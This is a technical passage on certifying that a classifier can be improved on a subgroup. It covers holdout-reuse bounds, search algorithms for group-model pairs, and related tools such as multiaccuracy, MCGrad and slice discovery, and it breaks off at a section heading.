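For each question, Thresholdout compares an average on the training data with the same average on the holdout data. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst could already compute. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and uses up one unit of a budget B. Because of the noise, the information revealed by successive answers accumulates more slowly, so the required sample size grows with √B instead of B. For certificates, B is 2/ε. Globus-Harris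 and colleagues note that noise would improve their bound by a factor of √(1/ε), or about 4.5 when ε is 0.05.

The bound's constants matter as well as its growth rate. To answer a million questions to within 1.25 points with a budget of 40, the theorem for Thresholdout requires about 7 billion examples. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not intended for direct use. In the coin-flip experiment, they used looser settings than the proof allows, and Thresholdout still prevented overfitting with 10,000 holdout cases, although its reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points. When they gave 20 of the attributes a real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

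Earlier methods needed about √k/α² examples to answer k adaptive questions to within α. In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues reduced this to about √k/α + 1/α², ignoring logarithmic factors, in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*. This is the best current bound, and it nearly matches the known lower bound. They verified the result with the proof checker Lean.

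Their method divides the holdout data into blocks and gives every case a weight. Each answer is a weighted average over the first block, with noise added. Before each answer, the method compares neighboring blocks and adjusts their weights if the blocks differ too much. The last block keeps equal weights and serves as the reference. Corrections become rarer from each block to the next, so the answers reveal less about the reference block than about any other.

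Gribelyuk and colleagues also give a version for questions about whether an average lies above a threshold, in which only a limited number of "above" answers add to the √k term. For certificates, the resulting bound grows like 1/ε², the same rate as for one pair fixed in advance, but it also contains the fifth power of a logarithm. For a million submissions at ε = 0.05, this factor is about 5 million, and the total exceeds 100 billion examples before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. At these settings, the counting argument behind CertificateChecker still requires the fewest examples.

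CertificateChecker can handle many submissions without randomness because it reports only a decision on each one, not an estimate of the gain, and it stops after a small number of acceptances. Methods that must answer each question with an estimate are more limited. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any such method without randomness into an error above 0.1 after about n log n questions. In the basic form of the attack, the analyst tracks every dataset consistent with the answers so far and asks questions for which any accurate answer rules out a large fraction of them. Once only the true dataset is left, the analyst can ask a question that overfits to it. Efficient randomized methods can answer about n² questions, which is still far fewer than the number of submissions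 CertificateChecker can handle.

### Pairs from a fixed class

An organization can avoid much of this difficulty by accepting only groups from a class G and competing models from a class H, both chosen in advance. If their VC dimensions are d_G and d_H, then about

(d_G + d_H + log(1/δ))/η²

examples, up to logarithmic factors, ensure that the holdout gain of every pair is within η of its true gain. Globus-Harris and colleagues adapt this result from earlier work on fairness across many groups. This kind of guarantee, which covers a whole class at once, is called uniform convergence.

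The dimensions add because the sample size depends on the logarithm of the number of different group and model pairs that the holdout set can distinguish. On n people, the groups in G can pick out at most roughly n^(d_G) different subsets, and the models in H can produce at most roughly n^(d_H) different labelings, so the number of pairs is at most roughly n^(d_G + d_H).

The guarantee covers every pair, so it holds even if submitters fitted theirs to the holdout data. Checking one fixed competing model on all 3.5 billion groups that 20 yes-or-no attributes can define takes about 330,000 examples at ε = δ = 0.05. This is far fewer than the 9.1 million needed for a million unrestricted submissions, but certificates outside the chosen classes are not considered.

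The guarantee also requires the audited model f to be fixed before anyone uses the holdout data. After an accepted pair changes f, the new model depends on those data. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore use a separate part of the data for each round when they train a model by repeatedly searching fixed classes for certificates. With up to 2/ε rounds, the total amount of data needed again grows like 1/ε³.

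### Confidence statements for many groups at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct confidence bounds that hold for many groups at once, so an auditor can use them to find the groups on which a single model performs badly. They bootstrap the holdout data, repeatedly drawing new datasets of the same size with replacement. For each new dataset, they calculate how far each group's average moves from its original value, scaled by the size of the group, and record the largest movement. The distribution of these largest movements determines the width of the bounds.

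Without the scaling, tiny groups would determine the bounds for every group because their averages vary so much. The method works even for infinitely many groups if their class has a finite VC dimension. Its guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold for all groups 90% of the time did so in 84% of trials with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600.

For Cherian and Candès, certifying a group means showing from data that the model performs acceptably on it, rather than exposing a fault. They limit the chance of making even one false certification. When they flag groups with poor performance, they instead limit the expected share of false flags, because a false alarm does less harm than false reassurance. They applied this to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. They flagged nearly every subgroup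 of people under 25 for a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average, while limiting the expected share of false flags to 10%.

A flag of this kind compares f with a target such as its average performance, so it does not show that the errors were avoidable. But the method works with any bounded measure that can be calculated for each case, so an auditor can use the loss of f minus the loss of a competing model h, with a target of zero. If the lower confidence bound for a group is above zero, the group and h form a certificate. In the yes-or-no version of the test, the statistic is the holdout gain, and the threshold comes from the bootstrap. The auditor must choose h without using the holdout data, but can pick groups from the class after seeing the results.

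*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bootstrap for finite lists of groups. To test a proposed set of group differences, the method reweights the holdout cases until their differences match the proposed ones, then measures how far the weights are from equal. In simulations, its confidence regions came closer to the intended coverage than the bootstrap's and took far less time to compute. The theory assumes that no group's share of the population is close to zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a test that adapts to the size of each group, because the usual large-sample approximations can fail for small intersections of attributes.

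## How can ordinary learning algorithms search for the group and the model together?

Checking a pair takes one pass over the holdout data, but somebody has to find the pair first. An auditor with n labeled cases and a collection C of allowed pairs can treat the search as an optimization problem and look for the pair in C with the largest gain on the data:

maximize gain(g, h) over all pairs (g, h) in C.

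Under the zero-one loss, this means maximizing the number of f's mistakes that h corrects in the group, minus the number of new mistakes h makes there.

The search is hard because the best group and the best competing model depend on each other. An auditor who first picks a group with a high error rate may choose blurry photographs that no model classifies better.

Training h first can fail too. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) studies classifiers that either predict a label or pass the case to a human expert. In one example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, while a straight boundary can classify only the smaller group well. A boundary trained on everybody will probably fit neither group, whereas one trained on the smaller group alone would complement the expert. The same can happen in an audit, with f in place of the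 expert, because an h trained on everybody is partly fitted to people whom f already classifies correctly.

Globus-Harris and colleagues give two methods that use standard learning algorithms to search for the group and the model together. One combines the two into a single classifier, and the other alternates between improving the group and improving the model.

### One classifier with three outputs

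The merged classifier p outputs 0, 1, or "?", where "?" means deferring to f. Any such p defines a pair consisting of a group g_p, which contains the inputs on which p does not defer, and a competing model h_p, which gives p's label on those inputs. The labels of h_p outside the group do not affect the gain, so the paper sets them to 0. Let K be the class of three-output classifiers that the auditor allows, and C_K the set of pairs they define.

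Each output has a cost on each case, which depends on whether f is right:

| Output of p | Cost if f is right | Cost if f is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "?" (defer to f) | 0 | 0 |
| The same label as f | 0 | 0 |
| The other label | +1 | −1 |

So p has a cost of 1 when it undoes a correct prediction and −1 when it fixes a wrong one. Cost-sensitive classification is the problem of finding the function in a class with the lowest average cost, when each output has its own cost on each case. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the p in K with the lowest average cost defines the pair in C_K with the largest gain.

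The gain of a pair is the average of the scores used to check it. Inside the group g_p, the cost is +1 if only f is right, −1 if only h_p is right, and 0 otherwise, which is the negative of the score. Outside the group, p defers, so the cost and the score are both 0. The average cost is therefore the negative of the gain of (g_p, h_p), so minimizing the average cost maximizes the gain.

Here is the calculation for seven patients, where label 1 means a complication.

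| Age | f predicts | True label | Cost of 0 | Cost of 1 | Cost of "?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 65 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose K contains the classifiers that split the patients at one age and give one output on each side. If the split is at 55, the costs for the younger three sum to 1 under label 0, 2 under label 1, and 0 under "?", so deferring is best. The costs for the older four sum to 0 under label 0 and −2 under label 1, so label 1 is best. The total is −2, and no other split has a total below −1.

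The group is therefore "over 55", and the competing model h predicts a complication for everyone in it. The group contains four of the seven patients. The classifier f is wrong about three of them and h is wrong about one, so the gain is 4/7 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 2/7. This is the average cost, −2/7, with the sign reversed.

### Training the three-output classifier

For a larger class, trying every function takes too long. Globus-Harris and colleagues use a shortcut for classifiers with two outputs, which Kearns, Neel and colleagues describe in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018). One regression model learns to predict the cost of label 0 from the features, and another does the same for label 1. For a new case, the classifier returns the label with the lower predicted cost.

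Kearns and colleagues use linear regressions. Globus-Harris and colleagues use two decision trees of depth 7, each of which applies up to seven tests to a case and then predicts a cost. The third output, deferring, needs no tree because its cost is always 0. The classifier therefore defers unless at least one tree predicts a negative cost.

For the seven patients, a one-split tree that predicts the cost of label 1 would split at age 55 and predict the average cost on each side, 2/3 for the younger patients and −1/2 for the older ones. The cost of label 0 is never negative in this data, so the tree for label 0 cannot predict a negative cost. The classifier therefore gives label 1 to everyone over 55 and uses f for everyone else, which is the best solution in K.

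If the two regressions predicted the expected costs exactly, choosing the lowest cost would be the best decision at every input. Trees of limited depth predict only averages over many inputs, so the resulting classifier need not have the lowest cost in any particular class of classifiers, and the theorem about the largest gain no longer applies. Kearns and colleagues note that the guarantees of their own algorithm likewise become heuristic when heuristics replace the exact solvers that the theory assumes.

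The two trees can miss part of a gain. Suppose 100 patients end up in the same leaf of both trees. For 20 of them f predicts 1 and is wrong about 15, and for the other 80 it predicts 0 and is wrong about 50. The average cost of label 0 is (5 − 15)/100 = −0.1, and that of label 1 is (30 − 50)/100 = −0.2. The classifier built from the trees therefore gives all 100 patients label 1, which removes a net 20 mistakes, whereas reversing f's prediction for all 100 would remove a net 30. The trees could find this reversal if f's prediction were one of the features.

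The groups can also be hard to describe. A tree of depth 7 has up to 128 leaves, so two such trees together can divide the inputs into as many as 16,384 regions, and the group consists of all the regions where the predicted cost is negative.

Small trees can be optimized exactly. Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, present a program that finds the best tree up to a given depth for many kinds of objective, including cost-sensitive classification. It works because the cost of a tree is the sum of the costs of its two subtrees, so the program can optimize each subtree separately. For the three-output problem, the lowest cost of a leaf is

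min(0, total cost of label 0, total cost of label 1),

where the 0 stands for deferring. The lowest cost of a deeper tree is the minimum, over all features, of the lowest costs of the two subtrees added together. The features must be yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 55. With 50 features, a direct calculation for depth 3 evaluates up to 100³, or a million, leaves, but for depth 7 it would be 100⁷, or 100 trillion. Van der Linden and colleagues reduce the work by storing the solutions of repeated subproblems and skipping branches that cannot be best, but exact search remains practical only for shallow trees.

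For images or text, the natural choice is a neural network with an extra output for "?". Research on deferring to experts provides a way to train it. In that setting, the combined system's error is the share of cases the classifier keeps and gets wrong, plus the share it passes on and the expert gets wrong. With f as the expert, this is the error of the repaired model f′, which uses h inside the group and f outside it. The gain is L(f) − L(f′), so training the system to make fewer mistakes is the same as searching for a group and a model h with a larger gain.

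*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that minimizing this error directly is intractable for most classes, because it changes in jumps. Developers therefore minimize a smooth substitute. The one that Mozannar and Sontag propose is, for each case,

−log s(y) − 1[f(x) = y] × log s(?),

where s(y) and s(?) are the shares that the network assigns to the true label and to deferring, and all the shares add up to 1. If f is wrong, only a higher share for the true label lowers the loss. If f is right, a higher share for deferring lowers it too. Mozannar and Sontag prove that if the network could represent every function, minimizing the expected value of this loss would give the best possible decisions.

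For a restricted class this guarantee can fail. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) constructs data on which a linear classifier and a linear rule for choosing who predicts together make no mistakes, but none of the earlier methods tested found a good pair. The paper proposes a new loss that leads to a perfect pair if the class contains one, but leaves open whether this loss also has the guarantee for unrestricted functions. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) constructs losses with both properties for a two-stage setting, in which the developer trains the predictors first and then learns when to use each one. In an audit, this would mean fixing h before choosing g, so h could not specialize in the cases that f gets wrong.

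### With two labels, predicting f's mistakes is enough

If there are only two labels, the gain of a pair (g, h) depends only on the set of inputs in g where h and f disagree. Inputs where they agree have no effect on the gain, and where they disagree, h must give the opposite label. Globus-Harris and colleagues do not state this simplification, but we can derive it from their costs.

Let m be a rule that flags these inputs, and read each flag as a prediction that f is wrong. The repaired model f′ reverses f's label wherever there is a flag and keeps it everywhere else. There are four cases:

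- If m flags an input and f is wrong, the reversal corrects the mistake.
- If m flags an input and f is right, the reversal creates a mistake.
- If m does not flag an input and f is wrong, f′ repeats the mistake.
- If m does not flag an input and f is right, f′ is also right.

So f′ makes a mistake exactly when m does, and the two have the same error rate. The gain of the pair is L(f) − L(f′), which gives

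gain(g, h) = L(f) − (error of m as a predictor of f's mistakes).

The rule "f is never wrong" is incorrect exactly where f makes a mistake, so its error rate is also L(f). A certificate is therefore a rule that predicts f's mistakes more accurately than this one, and its gain is the difference between the two error rates. Among the seven patients, "f is never wrong" is incorrect for three and "f is wrong about everyone over 55" is incorrect for one, so the gain is 2/7.

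The derivation also works in the other direction. For any rule m with a lower error than "f is never wrong", the inputs m flags form the group, and the reverse of f is the competing model. An auditor can therefore label each case by whether f got it wrong and train an ordinary classifier on these labels. ERM over a class of such rules finds the one with the largest gain, without a third output or any costs. This also avoids the problem with the two regression trees, because a single leaf that flags all 100 patients reverses f for each of them.

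Reversing f on a group helps only if f is wrong about more than half of its members. Suppose f has an overall error of 5%, and an auditor finds a group on which its error is 30%. Reversing f on the whole group would correct 30 mistakes per 100 members but create 70. If another model has an error of only 10% on this group, then the members on whom the two models disagree form a smaller group on which f is wrong more often than right. If f is not wrong more often than right on any set of inputs, it is Bayes optimal.

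The student team whose last pair cut a group's error from 56% to 32% found that group by training a classifier on the current model's errors. Reversing every prediction in the group would have left an error of 44%. The team's separate competing model could do better because it could agree with the current model about some members. The members on whom the two models disagreed flagged the current model's errors more accurately than the whole group did.

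With three or more labels, we can know that f is wrong without knowing which label is right. Suppose f labels a photograph "cat", and among photographs with the same features, 30% show cats, 25% dogs, 25% foxes and 20% rabbits. Then f is wrong 70% of the time, and a good predictor of mistakes would flag the photograph, but "cat" is still the best answer. The auditor needs a competing model to predict another label. The three-output method can be extended to this case with one output for each label and one for deferring, where the penalty for choosing a label is its loss minus the loss of f.

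### Alternating between the group and the model

An auditor may already have in mind a class of groups G, such as those defined by age and clinic, and a class of models H, such as those that use every medical measurement. Globus-Harris and colleagues' second method searches over these two classes directly. It starts with a group and a model, then improves one at a time.

To improve the model, the auditor holds the group g fixed. Only L(h, g) in the expression μ(g) × (L(f, g) − L(h, g)) then depends on h, so the best h is the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the members of g. The auditor finds it by running ERM over H on only those cases.

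To improve the group, the algorithm keeps h fixed and discards cases where f and h are both right or both wrong, since these add nothing to the gain. It labels each remaining case "in" if h is right and "out" if f is right, then trains g by ERM over G to predict these labels.

The second step gives the largest gain. Let F be the number of "in" cases in the data, and suppose g includes a of them and b of the "out" cases. The gain is then (a − b)/n. The rule g makes F − a mistakes by leaving out "in" cases and b mistakes by including "out" cases, for a total of F − (a − b). Since F does not depend on g, the group with the fewest mistakes has the largest gain.

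Suppose h predicts a complication for all seven patients. Both models are right about the 40-year-old, so that case drops out. The patients aged 60, 65 and 80 are "in", and those aged 30, 50 and 70 are "out". If groups are defined by a single age limit, the best one is "over 55", which is wrong only about the 70-year-old. F is 3 and there is one mistake, so a − b is 2 and the gain is again 2/7.

If G contained every possible group, this step would include each input at which h has a lower expected loss than f. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for adding an expert to a trained classifier. The system should defer to the expert when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the penalty for asking.

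Neither step can lower the gain, because the current choice is among the options compared in each step. The auditor continues as long as one of the steps raises the gain by at least ε. The gain lies between −1 and 1, so at most 2/ε steps can raise it by that much. For ε = 0.01 the limit is 200, but in practice it is usually much lower, because the gain can never exceed L(f).

When the search stops, no other model in H would raise the gain by ε or more with the same group, and no other group in G would do so with the same model. Such a pair is called an approximate local optimum. (Globus-Harris and colleagues' pseudocode stops after the first full round of both steps that adds less than ε. This can be too early, since even a small change in the group may make a much better model available. Testing each step separately before stopping closes this gap.)

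### How alternation gets stuck

A local optimum can be much worse than the best pair, because improving it may require changing the group and the model at the same time. Suppose A and B are the patients of two clinics, and H contains two models. The table shows the gain of each pair.

| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Clinic B | −0.01 | 0.10 |

If the search starts with clinic A, the better model is h₁, with a gain of 0.02. With h₁ fixed, the better group is clinic A, so the search stops. The pair (B, h₂) has five times the gain, but changing only the group or only the model first gives a pair with a gain of −0.01. If the search starts with clinic B, it finds h₂ immediately.

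The pair (A, h₁) is still a valid certificate, since it proves that f can be improved at clinic A. The result is misleading only if the auditor assumes that 0.02 is the largest possible gain.

The most obvious starting group, everybody, can be a particularly bad one. If the developer chose f by ERM over H and the auditor uses the same data, the best model in H for everybody is f itself. The two models agree on every case, so the gain is zero and the second step has no cases to train on. With new data, the auditor would get a model only slightly different from f.

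The usual remedy is to run the search from many starting points and keep the best result. Reasonable starting groups include each clinic, each age band, and the cases that a mistake predictor flags. An auditor can also start from the pair that the three-output method finds, if its group is in G and its model is in H. Alternating from there never lowers the gain on the data. Restarts take computing time but need no extra holdout data if G and H have limited VC dimension, because the uniform convergence guarantee already covers every pair in the two classes.

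If each random start has a 5% chance of leading to the best pair, the chance that 60 independent starts all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. But the auditor does not know each start's chance of success. If only one group in a million leads to the best pair, 60 random starts will almost certainly miss it, and nothing in the results will show that it exists.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the auditor chooses | What the algorithm must solve | What an exact solution guarantees |
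|---|---|---|---|
| Three outputs | One class K of classifiers that can defer | Cost-sensitive classification over K | The largest gain among pairs from K |
| Predicting mistakes (two labels) | One class of yes-or-no rules | ERM over that class | The largest gain from reversing f on a group in the class |
| Alternation | Separate classes G and H | ERM over G and ERM over H | A local optimum in G and H |

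Alternation gives the auditor the most control, since the type of group and the type of model can be chosen separately. An auditor who has to explain the result to a hospital may want a simple group, such as "women over 65 at the northern clinic", but allow the competing model to be as complicated as necessary. A three-output tree uses the same splits to decide who is in the group and which label they get, so its groups may depend on any of the features. The other two methods lose this separation, but they require solving only a single learning problem, which can be done exactly if the auditor has an algorithm for it.

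In principle, cost-sensitive classification can find the best pair for any G and H. For every g in G and h in H, let K contain the classifier that returns h(x) inside g and defers outside it. The lowest-cost classifier in K then gives the best pair. But standard software does not offer cost-sensitive classification for a class built this way, so theoretical papers often assume a pair oracle that solves the joint problem. Okoroafor's version treats a pair as a function with four outputs, two for the labels inside the group and two for the labels outside. The three-output method merges the two outside outputs into one, because the label h gives outside the group never affects the gain.

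Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, assume a similar oracle and cite the two methods above as ways to implement it. The first method needs one oracle for the merged class K, although they describe it as using separate cost-sensitive oracles for G and H. The difference matters because, as Okoroafor proves, separate oracles cannot in general solve the joint problem efficiently unless P = NP.

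Mozannar and colleagues provide an exact method for groups and models that are both defined by straight boundaries. They write the problem of deferring to an expert as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Replacing the expert with f turns this into a search for the best pair of group and model. The program has two yes-or-no variables for each case, one for whether the case is in the group and one for whether h is wrong about it. Multiplying these variables in the objective would make the problem harder to solve, so they use max(0, mistake − deferral) instead. This equals 1 only when h is wrong and the case is not deferred, and linear constraints can express it. Commercial solvers can handle moderately large datasets in this form, though 10,000 cases require 20,000 yes-or-no variables.

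### Repeating the search to train a model

Any of these methods can supply the pairs for a training loop. Globus-Harris and colleagues call theirs TrainByOpt. It takes a dataset, a collection C of pairs and a target ε, and works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into 2/ε equal parts, and start with any model f₀.
2. In each round, take an unused part and find the pair in C with the largest gain over the current model on that part.
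3. If this gain is at most 3ε/4, stop and return the current model.
4. Otherwise, update the model to use h inside g, and begin the next round.

If f₀ is the audited model, the first round audits it and the later rounds repair it. If f₀ is a trivial model, such as one that always predicts 0, the loop trains a classifier from scratch.

(The paper's pseudocode computes the gain on the whole dataset, but its proof uses a separate part in each round.) Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that if the total number of examples is at least about

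(d_G + d_H + log(1/δ))/ε³,

up to logarithmic factors, then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned model is ε-optimal with respect to C. The loop solves the search problem at most 2/ε times.

The proof uses uniform convergence to show that, in every round, every pair's measured gain is within ε/8 of its true gain. If the loop stops, the largest measured gain was at most 3ε/4, so no pair has a true gain above 7ε/8, and the model is ε-optimal. If the loop continues, the pair it uses has a true gain of at least 5ε/8, so the update lowers the overall loss by more than ε/2. Fewer than 2/ε such updates are possible, so the loop must reach a round with no sufficiently good pair and stop before it runs out of parts.

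This guarantee needs a lot of data. For ε = 0.05 there are 40 parts, and each must be large enough to measure gains to within 0.625 percentage points. Even for a single pair fixed in advance, allowing a 5% chance of a larger error, that takes about 189,000 examples per part, or 7.6 million in total. The New York employment dataset that Globus-Harris and colleagues use has 196,966 people. Deng and colleagues restate the theorem as a bound on how far the model's error on a group can be above that of the best model in H. For a fixed group, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as much data. With less data than the theorem requires, an auditor can search on the training data and check each pair on a holdout set. Accepted pairs can still be reliable, but the theorem does not cover the model that the loop returns.

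The proof also assumes that each search finds the best pair in C. If each search instead comes within α of the largest measured gain, then by the same argument no pair has a true gain above 7ε/8 + α when the loop stops. Alternation guarantees no such α, as the example of the two clinics shows. Suppose ε is 0.02 and every search starts with clinic A. The first round finds (A, h₁), whose gain of 0.02 is above the threshold of 0.015, so the model is updated to use h₁ at clinic A. In the second round, h₁ is still the best model for clinic A, but it is already in use there, so the gain is zero. With h₁ fixed, switching to clinic B would give a gain of −0.01. The loop therefore stops and returns a model that (B, h₂) could still improve by 10 percentage points.

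## Which other methods look for groups where a model fails, and do they yield certificates?

The searches described so far maximize the gain of a pair. Many other tools look for groups where a model's scores are too high or too low, or where it makes unusually many mistakes. Some of these tools also return a corrected model. The others return only the group, so the auditor still has to find a model that does better there.

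### Predicting the error in the scores

Many classifiers first compute a score s(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the label is 1, and predict 1 if the score is above 1/2. The residual of a case is its score minus its true label. If the average residual r on a group is not zero, subtracting r from every member's score gives a better estimate. The average squared error in the group becomes

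E[(s − r − y)²] = E[(s − y)²] − 2r × E[s − y] + r² = E[(s − y)²] − r²,

because E[s − y] is r. The group and the shifted scores are therefore a certificate under squared error, with a gain of μ(g) × r².

*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) builds an audit on this idea. They call a model multiaccurate if the average of c(x) × (s(x) − y) is at most α for every function c in a chosen class. When c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this average is the group's share of the population times its average residual. They train an ordinary regression to predict the residual from the features instead of trying every c. If the regression's predictions correlate with the residual, their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, lowers the scores where the predicted residual is positive, raises them where it is negative, and audits the result again. They prove that it stops after a number of rounds proportional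 to 1/α².

Better scores do not always mean fewer wrong labels. In each of these three groups the average residual is 0.2, so the correction lowers every score by 0.2:

- Everyone has a score of 0.9, and 70% have label 1. The new score is 0.7, the prediction is still 1, and the error rate stays at 30%.
- Everyone has a score of 0.6, and 40% have label 1. The new score is 0.4, so the prediction changes to 0 and the error rate falls from 60% to 40%.
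- Half the members have a score of 0.55 and half have 0.95, and 55% of each half have label 1. The new scores are 0.35 and 0.75. The first half now gets the label 0, and its error rate rises from 45% to 55%.

In the third group, the scores of the first half were already right. Among people with the same score, replacing the score with the true rate changes the label only if they lie on opposite sides of 1/2. In that case, the classifier was wrong about more than half of these people, which is exactly when reversing its label helps.

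Kim and colleagues also audit the inputs that f labels 0 and those it labels 1 separately. This matters most when f returns only labels. A false positive then has a residual of +1 and a false negative has a residual of −1, so a group with equally many of each has an average residual of zero. Among inputs that f labels 1, the average residual is the share of wrong labels, and the regression predicts f's mistakes.

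They tested the method on a network they had trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs to tell men from women. They audited it with 855 photographs from the Gender Shades benchmark and tested the result on 415 others. Five rounds lowered the overall error from 9.9% to 3.9%, although the auditing algorithm had no labels for skin color. For dark-skinned people, 46.4% of the test set, the error fell from 18.8% to 7.3%. This group and the corrected model form a pair with an estimated gain of 0.464 × 11.5, or 5.3 percentage points. Retraining the last two layers of the network on the same photographs lowered the overall error to 2.2%, so the corrected model was still well short of the best achievable.

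The error fell most for dark-skinned women, from 39.8% to 12.5%, but this group cannot be part of a certificate. A group must be defined by a rule on the inputs, but "woman" is the label the classifier has to predict. A model that labels everyone a woman makes no mistakes on women, so having a lower error than f on women alone doesn't prove that a model is better. The error on men rose from 0.4% to 1.8%. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it allows the error on a group to rise to three times its original value plus a small allowance. By contrast, the update rule for certificates leaves every prediction outside the group unchanged.

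On income data, an audit with 3,017 people lowered the error from 19.3% to 14.7%. Separate networks for each combination of race and gender, trained on the same 3,017 people, had an error of 19.7%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that poor training of the original model may explain part of the improvement. That would not weaken a certificate, because a certificate shows that f can be improved, whatever the cause of its errors.

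### Adding the score as a feature

Multicalibration is stricter than multiaccuracy. It requires the scores to be right on average both in each group as a whole and among members of the group with similar scores. That requirement would have separated the two halves of the third group above.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a method that Meta uses to achieve this on a large scale. It trains gradient-boosted decision trees, a sum of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees receive f's own score as an extra feature. A leaf can then stand for a group such as "women under 30 with scores between 0.5 and 0.6", and nobody has to list the groups in advance. Because each correction changes which people have similar scores, the program repeats the training with the new scores. It stops when the log loss on validation data no longer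 falls. (The log loss of a case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true label.)

Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with earlier methods on 11 public datasets. MCGrad reduced the worst miscalibration over a very large collection of groups by 56.1% on average, while the original multicalibration algorithm, which needs a list of groups, reduced it by 1.4%. On the groups in that list, MCGrad's reduction was 54%, compared with 51% for the best earlier method. MCGrad's running time does not grow with the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while the two earlier methods that use lists took 1,292 and 5,019. At Meta, MCGrad lowered the log loss of 88.7% of 120 models in production.

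If the log loss also falls on new data, the corrected model and the group of all inputs form a certificate under log loss. This does not show that f's labels were suboptimal, because the log loss can fall without any label changing. To check the labels, an auditor can compare the two models' error rates. If the corrected model's error rate is lower, it beats f on the group of inputs where their labels differ, and its gain there is the whole difference in error.

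### Searching combinations of feature values

Slice discovery is the search for understandable groups, or slices, on which a model has a high error. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, a program for tabular data. It starts with groups defined by one feature value, such as "married", and measures how much higher the average loss is inside each group than outside it, in units of standard deviation. The program reports a group if this effect size is above a threshold and the difference is statistically significant. It adds conditions only to groups that don't meet both criteria, and stops once it has found the requested number of groups.

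This order favors large, simple groups, but it can hide a much worse group inside one that the program has already reported. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, instead find the groups with the highest values of

a × (error in the group / overall error − 1) − (1 − a) × (1 / share of the population − 1),

where a sets the weight of error against size. Their program can skip most of the search without missing a top group. Adding a condition can only remove members, so neither the size of a group nor its total error can grow. From these two facts the program calculates the highest score that any narrower group could reach, and drops the whole branch if that is too low.

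On a census dataset with 14 features, SliceLine completed the search in at most 68 seconds. On 192 million advertising records, it searched combinations of up to six conditions in 42 minutes on a cluster of computers. Pruning works less well when features are strongly correlated, because groups with many conditions then stay large. On three datasets with strongly correlated features or very many features, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions. The results are exact only up to the number of conditions searched, and only for groups above a minimum size, usually 1% of the data.

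Neither program produces a competing model, and a group's high error may be unavoidable. For example, Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder by planting problematic groups in which they flipped each label with a probability of 50%. This made the labels random, so every model has an error rate of 50% on these groups. A slice finder should report such a group, but there is no certificate for it because no competing model can do better. In real census data, Slice Finder reported married people, and Chung and colleagues concluded that the model could be improved for them, but the high loss alone does not support this conclusion.

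### From a high-error group to a certificate

To turn a reported group g into a certificate, the auditor has to train a competing model on the group's members, as in the alternating method, and check the group and model together on a holdout set. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) argues more generally that slice discovery can supply candidates as long as the validation is separate from the search that produced them.

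To choose which groups to try first, the auditor can calculate μ(g) × L(f, g), the share of the population that is in g and misclassified. No competing model can gain more than this on g. Suppose the overall error is 5%, a small group with 2% of the population has an error of 30%, and a large group with 40% of the population has an error of 6%. With a at 0.95, the value in Sagadeeva and Boehm's main tests, SliceLine gives the small group a score of 2.3 and the large one about 0.1, even though the largest possible gain is 0.6 points on the small group and 2.4 points on the large one.

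If the auditor already has a competing model h, a slice finder can search for the group directly. Chung and colleagues mention that Slice Finder can compare two models by using the difference in their losses as the loss. If this difference is the loss of f minus the loss of h, the search becomes the group step of the alternating method once its test is changed. Slice Finder tests whether the difference is larger inside the group than outside, but a certificate requires the difference inside the group to be above zero. A group where h is slightly worse than f would pass Slice Finder's test if h were much worse than f outside it.

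SliceLine's pruning also needs a new bound, since differences in loss can be negative. Under the zero-one loss, we can count the group members for whom h is right and f is wrong. Adding conditions cannot increase this count, and dividing it by the size of the dataset gives an upper bound on the gain of the group and of every narrower one. *BehaviorBox* (2025) applies slice finding to performance differences between two language models, where the competing model is also known from the start.

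### Clustering images

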